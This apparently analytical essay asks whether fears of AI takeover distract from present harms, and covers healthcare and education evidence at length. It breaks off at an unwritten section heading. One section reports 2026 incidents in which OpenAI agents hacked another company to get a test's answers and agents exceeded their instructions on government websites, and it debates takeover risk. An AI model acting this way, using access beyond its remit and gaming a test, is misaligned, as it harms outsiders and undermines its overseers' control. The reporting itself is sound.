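Some people who fear an AI takeover say that talk of present harms hinders efforts to prevent one. Mowshowitz thinks campaigns about AI ethics have so discredited the word "safety" that the Trump administration and many people in Congress dismiss it, but that they will listen to the case about extinction once someone explains it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small present-day problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others worry that present harms will draw away money and talent. For example, a funder who thinks bias is the real problem may pay for a fairer system and consider the job done, while companies go on building more powerful ones.

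People who want to halt AI development add that a halt would also help with present harms, or at least give everyone time to deal with them, whereas making software fairer wouldn't prevent a takeover. For clinics, this argument is no stronger than the reverse claim by Richards and colleagues, because a ban on training more powerful models wouldn't switch off the triage program a hospital bought last year.

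Mowshowitz says that the two concerns don't compete, and also that one has hurt the other. These claims are consistent because the first is about people's worries and the second is about a movement's reputation. But if campaigns about bias can make Washington ignore warnings of extinction, then warnings of extinction might make some other government ignore complaints about bias.

Evidence about whether extinction headlines make readers less worried about biased software doesn't settle whether headlines about biased software make them less worried about extinction. The second effect could occur without the first, because a program that misreads X-rays doesn't sound capable of taking over the world, while fear of takeover gives people no similar reason to dismiss bias. The distraction claim describes the first effect, which is the one that matters for patients and pupils.

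### Whether takeover is still speculative

People who call takeover a distraction usually call it speculative too. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said in April 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" and took attention away from what matters now. The distraction argument depends heavily on takeover being speculative, because if it is a real danger too, attention spent on it may not be wasted.

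The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 were a small part of what people had called speculative. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks because, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, more capable models are riskier to develop and test, even inside the company. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

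In 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter warned readers about "sci-fi" presented as science. In August 2026, Joseph Perla, the founder of an AI company, used the same word to describe the news. "This is sci-fi stuff," he said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), explaining why researchers across the industry were worried.

Sceptics accept that the break-ins happened but blame OpenAI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues that there was no "rogue" agent in the July incident, because OpenAI was running a hacking test and systems built for that test are designed to get round restrictions and into servers. He thinks the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, agrees, noting that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test. She argues that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", because the company described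 its own negligence as proof of how powerful its models were.

The sceptics also object to the language. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, says OpenAI itself encouraged people to see the models as human-like by reporting that they had "gone rogue". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives this complaint some support, explaining that even the verb "says" can lead readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. "Escaped" and "cheated" presumably have a stronger effect. Freire and colleagues suggest thinking of such a system as an "agentic tool", which can pursue a goal with some independence but has no human-like motives.

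Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that OpenAI was responsible for what its models did and also didn't fully control them. He finds it absurd to call the break-in a marketing stunt, since OpenAI failed to notice it for several days and the police became involved. He also thinks it hardly matters whether the models learned this from science fiction in their training data, since that would be one more reason to worry.

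Newton's argument is stronger than Newport's. The danger in a takeover scenario is that a system pursuing a goal takes steps nobody wanted, whether or not the system is malicious or the company is careful. OpenAI asked its models to pass a hacking test, and they broke into another company to get the answers. Newport is right that OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but it hadn't asked them to hack that company.

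All the same, the incidents are a long way from human extinction. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that loss of control was "no longer an academic topic", but the companies disclosed only limited damage. Ball, a sceptic, still called takeover a fantasy in September, arguing that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

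More incidents of this size may not change many minds, because optimists and pessimists about AI mostly agree about what has already happened. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract and compare the two sides' reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they rarely disagreed about current facts, but they did disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and a break-in is also evidence about causes, since anyone who expected the test environment to hold now has reason to reconsider. But it isn't evidence about whether people could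 recover from a failure by a much more capable system.

The claim that AI systems can get past the limits their makers set and harm outsiders can no longer fairly be called speculative, though the forecast that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade still can. Critics can still argue that takeover is much less likely than another patient being misdiagnosed, but they then have to compare probabilities rather than dismiss takeover as imaginary. Grunewald came to think this comparison was the only argument worth having, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about distraction. That goes too far, because how likely takeover is and whether stories about it distract people are separate questions.

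Klonick has an objection that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. She concedes that safety researchers "can plausibly claim vindication", but thinks the fear of extinction leads politicians to the wrong rules. The obvious answer to a machine that is too powerful is a kill switch, while the answer to a careless company is to make it report incidents, let outsiders audit its tests and pay for the harm it does to others. On this view, takeover stories could do damage even while they increase interest in regulating AI, because a kill switch doesn't give a patient injured by a hospital's software anyone to sue.

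## Present-day AI harms in healthcare and how they came to notice

Critics who call takeover stories a distraction can point to years of trouble with AI in medicine, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. Occasionally, someone can identify a patient who was harmed. More often, researchers have counted a program's mistakes without finding out what happened to the patients, and some fears rest only on a good reason to expect harm. The difference matters because ignoring a proven injury is a more serious omission for a newspaper than ignoring a suspected risk.

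### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case dates from October 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more of a nurse's time. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but need is hard to reduce to one number, so the program predicted each patient's medical bills instead.

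Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $6,000. A program that ranked patients' needs by their predicted costs would rank the first patient as needier, even if its predictions were perfect. Black patients in the United States were more often in the second patient's position, so a Black patient tended to be sicker than a white patient with the same score. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias, the use of a biased substitute for what the model should predict. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs wouldn't have exposed the problem.

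Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting the score would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, figures that also appear in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The team measured the error by comparing scores with medical records, but didn't count how many people fell ill because they had no nurse. They also warned, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. They later built a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

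Newspapers covered the study as soon as it came out, and New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* attributes regulators' growing scrutiny of medical algorithms partly to revelations like this and partly to reports that insurers were using algorithms to refuse care.

### Insurers and nursing care

The most serious of those reports is also about UnitedHealth. More than half of the Americans eligible for Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, now get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer saves money whenever it refuses care. Most plans require prior authorisation for expensive treatment, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it starts. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after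 a stroke or a broken hip, costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

naviHealth, which Optum bought in 2020, manages such stays for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its program, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the person will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, tells the story of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

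UnitedHealth says that people, not software, make the final decision. But naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day stay, 1 per cent is about four hours. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient for whom a naviHealth document appears to predict 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer says the refusal came on day 17.

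The same Senate staff obtained figures that UnitedHealthcare had never published. The company refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled the requests.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the US health department's inspector general in June 2026, gives more recent figures for 19 insurers in June 2024. Out of every 1,000 requests for admission, the insurers refused about 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of those refusals and won about 21. Nobody knows how many of the other 98 were also wrong. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the total number of wrong refusals may not be far above 21. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be about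 114. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor sends better paperwork, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was careless.

None of this shows how much the software contributed to the refusals. The inspector general doesn't attribute them to AI, and the Senate staff call their data troubling whether people or predictive technology made the decisions. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict doesn't decide admissions, though the health news site STAT has reported otherwise. Lokken's family complains of a stay cut short rather than a refused admission, and in the summer of 2026 senators were still asking insurers how often stays are cut short.

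The inspector general found that naviHealth refused 14 per cent of requests, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. Using naviHealth instead of an insurer's own staff was associated with about 30 more refusals per 1,000 requests. This comparison is rough, because the patients may have differed and in-house reviewers may use software too.

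Another UnitedHealthcare tool provides better evidence that automation increases refusals. In early 2021 a company committee considered a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. According to the minutes, tests had led to faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher rate of refusals. The company said this was because reviewers using the tool had found evidence against treatment that they had previously missed. The high success rate of later appeals gives some reason to doubt this explanation, though it may be true. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

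### Where the lawsuits stand

Lokken's estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The families say an algorithm decided insurance claims, although the company's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide them.

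In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted the families much of the information they sought. UnitedHealth must disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to take over doctors' decisions, and who sits on the company's AI review board. It does not have to disclose the program's data, rules and source code, because the magistrate judge didn't think they were relevant to a contract claim.

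In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that stops customers from suing over prices already filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) replies that the company has known the families' theory of damages for years, which is that members overpaid for insurance that promised human review. On that theory, the families could win without proof of how many patients got worse. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. No court has yet decided whether anyone was wrongly denied care because of nH Predict.

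Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. A third case concerns Cigna's PxDx, a program that checks whether a procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. The complaint alleges that it let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found three of the patients had no standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment. The case continues with other patients. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a trial is unlikely before late 2027.

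A widely shared figure in this dispute is misleading. In late September 2026, a social media post presented as breaking news claimed that UnitedHealth's AI had a "90% error rate". Potter, a persistent critic of the industry, traces the number to the 2023 complaint, where it is the share of appeals that patients won. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so the figure can't describe the refusals that nobody challenged.

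### Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026 the government began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required the kind of advance approval that insurers do. The pilot, known as WISeR, covers a short list of procedures in six states. Officials say some of these procedures are prone to overuse and fraud. Technology companies review each request with AI, and a licensed clinician must approve any refusal.

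Injury is easier to see here than in the UnitedHealth case, although the evidence comes from individual accounts. Senator Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report* describes a man in Washington State named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. His doctor recommended a steroid injection that Medicare had previously covered with little delay. The reviewers refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. After the injection he could walk again. If the account is accurate, the new process caused him several weeks of avoidable pain, but the account doesn't show whether the AI or the clinician made the mistake.

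Hospitals in the state report longer waits. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that decisions that used to take three days now take 15 to 20, and that one provider had nearly 100 patients waiting for the same kind of injection. The digital-rights group EFF obtained government records showing that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

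Other figures are less alarming. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Some of the remaining refusals may have spared patients treatment they didn't need. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few people use the services involved.

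### Invented sentences and unsafe advice

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. In 2024 Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and colleagues published *Careless Whisper*, a test of OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38 per cent had harmful content, such as violence the speaker had never mentioned. Invented passages were more common when the speaker paused a lot, apparently because the program keeps producing likely words during silence.

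An error rate of 1 per cent of short clips can mean a much higher rate per consultation. If a consultation consisted of 50 clips, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of containing invented text, about 40 per cent of consultations would contain some. The real rate may well be lower, since these recordings weren't made in clinics, the tests date from 2023 and medical companies add their own checks. So the risk to patients is plausible but inferred from errors measured elsewhere. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on this risk and said that some 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla deleted the original recordings, so doctors couldn't check a doubtful note against what the patient had said.

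Chatbots give medical advice to patients without a doctor reading it first. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned some to use a chatbot and the rest to use whatever source they liked. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the people who chose their own source. Chatbot users left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered.

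The study measured error on invented cases, using models that are now old. A better model might prompt the patient for the missing details, though it would still depend on the patient's answers. The study's results don't support the idea that chatbots made people's decisions worse on average, because the comparison group did just as badly.

In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised.

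### Whether doctors lose their skill

The fear that doctors who rely on AI will get worse without it was mostly theoretical until August 2025, when Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study from four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors there had begun using a program that highlights suspicious growths on screen during a colonoscopy, but they still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the program with those from the three months after.

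Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without it. Newspapers around the world reported the result within days. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives reasons for caution: the examinations were not randomly assigned, the periods were short, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed.

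A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
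|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the program. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the program was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but it excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69.

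The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Polish team counted adenomas, while the Norwegian team counted polyps by size. The Polish doctors were also switching between examinations with and without the program, which might encourage them to pay less attention when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. AI may also help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. On this evidence, lasting loss of skill is a plausible risk. Budzyń's study is an early warning of it, but the best later trial didn't confirm the finding.

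### What patients would lose without AI

Even if some doctors lose skill, patients may still benefit overall while AI is in use. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reviews several randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more adenomas and miss fewer. However, many of the extra growths were tiny, and nobody has followed patients for long enough to know whether fewer die of cancer. Doctors using AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, so some patients had tissue removed unnecessarily.

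Breast screening provides stronger evidence. In Sweden, Kristina Lång's team randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, which suggests that screening with AI did not miss more tumours.

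Critics who want newspapers to cover AI in hospitals should want them to cover this trial too. Its success doesn't help Edgerly or Lokken's family, since a program that reads scans has little in common with one that limits nursing care, except that both are called AI. The tools with the best trial evidence are mostly ones that doctors chose to help them find disease, whereas insurers introduced nH Predict and PxDx without any published trial of patient outcomes.

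### How long the harms stayed hidden

The main reasons the public hears little about AI harms in healthcare may have nothing to do with takeover stories. Companies keep their programs secret, few rules require anyone to report what goes wrong, and patients often don't know that software played a part in their treatment.

Insurers had to report the overall share of prior authorisation requests they refused. At UnitedHealthcare, that share rose only from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 7.6 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, its refusal rate for care after a hospital stay, including care in nursing facilities, rose from 8.7 to 22.7 per cent. Such care makes up a small part of all requests, so a regulator or reporter looking at the published figure would have seen nothing unusual.

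Reporting rules for medical injuries leave similar gaps. American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but an insurer's prediction program, a note-taking tool or a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't count as a device. Even professional bodies have trouble finding out which algorithms are in use. In public comments collected in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one insurer said algorithms were part of "almost every aspect of our business", while a medical organisation asked for basic information about which ones existed.

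Patients are in the weakest position, and the Cigna ruling suggests that they can't easily tell which program, if any, refused their claim. Three patients sued over PxDx, but the judge accepted the company's evidence that PxDx hadn't refused their claims. Henry Bair argues more generally in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the more openly officials explain what an algorithm does, the easier it is for patients and clinicians to contest its decisions.

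The harms largely became public when someone obtained the records, regardless of what else was in the news. This is what we would expect if concealment is the main obstacle to noticing them.

| Harm | Time before the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Biased scores for extra care | Several years | Obermeyer's team could compare the scores with one hospital's medical records |
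| nH Predict at UnitedHealth | July 2019 to March 2023 | STAT's reporters obtained internal documents |
| UnitedHealthcare's rising refusals | 2019 to October 2024 | Senate staff collected 280,000 pages from three insurers |
| Delays and refusals under WISeR | A few months | Hospitals complained to a senator, and EFF requested government records |

The dates count against the distraction claim. UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose most steeply between 2020 and 2022, so the takeover scare of 2023 can't explain why nobody noticed at the time. STAT published its first investigation of nH Predict on 13 March 2023, just before the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Senate inquiry began on 17 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, and continued for the next year and a half while people argued about extinction. The misleading post about UnitedHealth's error rate spread less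 than three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when, according to Marcetic, everyone was thinking about superintelligence.

Health officials don't seem to have lost sight of practical problems either. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) analysed eight World Health Organization reports on future technology from 2021 to 2024. The reports concentrated on problems such as bias and poor data, and hardly mentioned existential risk or superintelligence outside their introductions. But six of the eight came out before 2023, and one would hardly expect AI takeover to dominate a health agency's reports.

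Exposure hasn't always led to much improvement. In February 2024 the Medicare agency reminded insurers that they must consider each patient's circumstances, yet Humana's refusal rate for nursing-facility care rose from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 13.5 per cent in June 2024. In Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a Democratic and a Republican senator complain that insurers can still hide the full extent of their refusals because the reporting rules are incomplete. The inspector general has asked the agency to collect figures for each type of care, much as Senate staff did in 2024.

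Takeover stories could still distract the public from harms that are concealed, and the distraction could do more damage because those harms are hard to uncover. A reporter can write about an extinction warning in an afternoon, but finding out how an insurer uses an algorithm may take months of work with reluctant sources. If an editor moves a reporter from that investigation to the takeover story, the public may never hear about the algorithm, and later counts of articles won't include the abandoned investigation. The table lists only harms that somebody uncovered, so it can't show how many others remain hidden or whether more reporters would have found them.

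## Present-day AI harms in education and how they came to notice

In healthcare, AI's harms stayed hidden largely because companies kept their programs secret. Secrecy matters less in education, where much of the AI consists of chatbots that pupils found for themselves. The main fear is that pupils learn less when they let chatbots do their work, which they usually do willingly. Schools and universities also use AI to check essays for cheating, predict who will drop out, and scan messages and corridors for danger. When one of these systems is wrong, an institution may unfairly treat someone who had no say in whether it was used.

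Unfair treatment is often easier to recognise than lost learning. A student who wrote their own essay knows that an accusation of cheating is false, but working out how much a pupil would have learned without a chatbot requires a comparison with similar pupils who didn't use one.

### Practice with a chatbot, exam without one

The best evidence that a chatbot can cause pupils to learn less comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment there in the autumn of 2023 and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice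 problem.

The classes differed only in the help pupils had during practice. The school had put pupils into classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had an ordinary chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had the same model, supplied with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not answers.

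| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave only hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the book group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those whose chatbot gave hints did more than twice as well as the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

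The researchers concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch. It gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, but if it had taught pupils wrong methods, they should have lost the most marks on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. An earlier draft of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports little sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind. If the researchers are right, the much more accurate chatbots of 2026 don't solve the problem, because a pupil who copies a correct answer still hasn't practised.

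Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Random assignment makes this a causal finding, but a narrow one. It concerns one school, one subject and an exam taken straight after practice, and the loss was about five marks in 100. The researchers made it public themselves in July 2024, and outlets such as The Hechinger Report, which covers education, soon described it to teachers and parents.

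### Homework in a Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied what happens when pupils choose their own chatbot and use it at home, with no researcher limiting their access. They used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied exam results, homework marks, and the times at which pupils opened and submitted each assignment. A survey in June 2025 asked pupils when they had started using generative AI. About 80 per cent had started by then, compared with almost none in 2022.

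Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so the researchers compared changes over time between pupils who used it and pupils who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a pupil's average falls from 100 to 82 after she starts using a chatbot, while the average of similar pupils who never use one rises from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is a fall of 19 points, because she would presumably have gained a point without the chatbot.

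Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18 per cent higher and they finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Entrance exam marks fell more slowly, but after two years they were down by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college.

The losses were concentrated among pupils who seemed to be letting AI do their homework. After more than five months of AI use, 81 per cent of users finished assignments faster than the quickest non-users. These users got high homework marks but did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

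The estimates are causal only if users and non-users would otherwise have progressed in the same way. A pupil who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and also stop revising, and the estimates would then wrongly include the effect of not revising. Strömberg and colleagues answer that the two groups' marks moved together until the users started. A fall of more than 20 per cent in six months was also extremely rare among non-users, affecting only five in the whole sample.

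That is a good answer, but the size of the effect remains puzzling. The time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 per cent of a pupil's weekly study, which seems too little to lower marks by a fifth. The researchers suspect that pupils were also handing smaller tasks to AI and getting less out of lessons. The effect is in the same direction as in the Turkish experiment, but the loss may not be 20 per cent elsewhere. Even in this county, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in mid-2025, perhaps because pupils and teachers were adapting.

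American evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues on ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Pupils' work patterns changed only on problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot, and the change disappeared under supervision. AI is the likely explanation, although the researchers couldn't see whether pupils had used it.

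Rogelberg (2026) reported the Chinese findings for *Fortune* in July, within weeks of the paper's date, under the title *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*. In August the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed them in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*.

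### "Cognitive surrender"

In a report dated 13 August 2026, a committee of professors, students and staff at MIT wrote that a correct answer from a chatbot can create an illusion of learning and lead to "cognitive surrender", in which students turn to AI at the first hint of struggle. The phrase, which the committee took from an earlier psychology paper, caught on that autumn.

The committee spent five months holding meetings, listening to students and instructors, and studying surveys. It reported that fewer students were coming to office hours or joining online discussions, and it had heard anecdotally that study groups were shrinking. Students said the temptation to use AI was strongest when they feared missing a deadline. This testimony is useful, but it comes from one university, and the committee didn't measure what students had learned with and without AI. It wrote only of "early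 signals" that relying on chatbots weakens memory and critical thinking. It recommended more oral exams, more portfolios and regular in-person work in every subject, rather than a general ban.

Some of the coverage was less careful. 科技小蘑菇 (2026) announced in the headline of *麻省理工学院新发现*, on the Chinese site ifeng, that MIT had discovered that AI was causing students' cognitive decline.

Readers can also easily confuse the committee's report with a 2025 experiment at the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. According to The Decoder, 54 people, mostly college students, were split into groups that wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used the chatbot had more trouble recalling what they had written. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, describes a later experiment in which people did worse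 on some fraction problems after researchers took their AI assistant away. The headline overstates this result by presenting it as a decline in brain performance. Both experiments can support causal conclusions, but only about short-term effects.

Teachers' accounts are more alarming. A teacher interviewed for a Brookings Institution report, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, said that students "can't reason" and "can't solve problems". In *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI*, Medina recalls asking a New York English class about irony in Kate Chopin's fiction. One pupil replied, "I use ChatGPT. How am I supposed to know that?" Teachers see their pupils every day and may notice a change before researchers do, but they can't easily separate the effect of chatbots from that of phones. The MIT committee also points out that educators have complained about fragmented attention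 for at least two decades.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology in which 54 per cent said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent said they used it as a shortcut to answers. The Chinese records suggest that far more pupils take the shortcut. College students may have more self-control than teenagers, or people may report better habits in surveys than timestamps would show.

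Companies that sell AI to schools also acknowledge the problem. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review, reports that general-purpose chatbots can damage critical thinking when pupils use them without guidance.

### Tutors that helped

Other trials have found that AI can improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave physics students at Harvard one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work through problems together. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. The comparison was demanding, since active learning usually works better than a lecture. But as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes, the gains were immediate, and they don't show that AI tutoring helps in general.

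*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model, in British secondary schools, where it drafted messages to pupils on a mathematics platform. A human tutor checked each message and sent most of them unchanged. Pupils with this help solved a new problem on the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with a human tutor alone. The researchers acknowledge that measuring lasting effects would take a different kind of study.

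Several other trials are encouraging:

- High-school pupils whose tutor used GPT-4o to choose problems for each of them did better in their final test than a comparison group, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores*. The gain was 0.15 standard deviations.
- Vanzo (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in high-school classes. Learning did not suffer, and one group improved more than its comparison group.
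- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found gains of 17 per cent with ChatGPT's mathematics hints and under 2 per cent with no help.
- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Nigeria that randomly assigned 759 secondary pupils to practise English with a chatbot or to a group without AI. The chatbot group did better in the final test.

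*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial that gave a random half of 153 students on a mathematical proof course earlier access to AI support. Earlier access raised their homework marks by about 2.6 points but had no detectable effect on their next exam marks.

Most of the successful tools gave guidance that someone had planned, and in Britain a person also checked it. Few teenagers doing homework late at night have planned guidance or a person to check it. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* therefore warns that the losses from uncontrolled use could far outweigh the gains from the Bank's own controlled programmes. These trials support Mollick's hope for a universal tutor, but they also suggest that giving every pupil a chatbot won't be enough to achieve it.

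### False accusations of cheating

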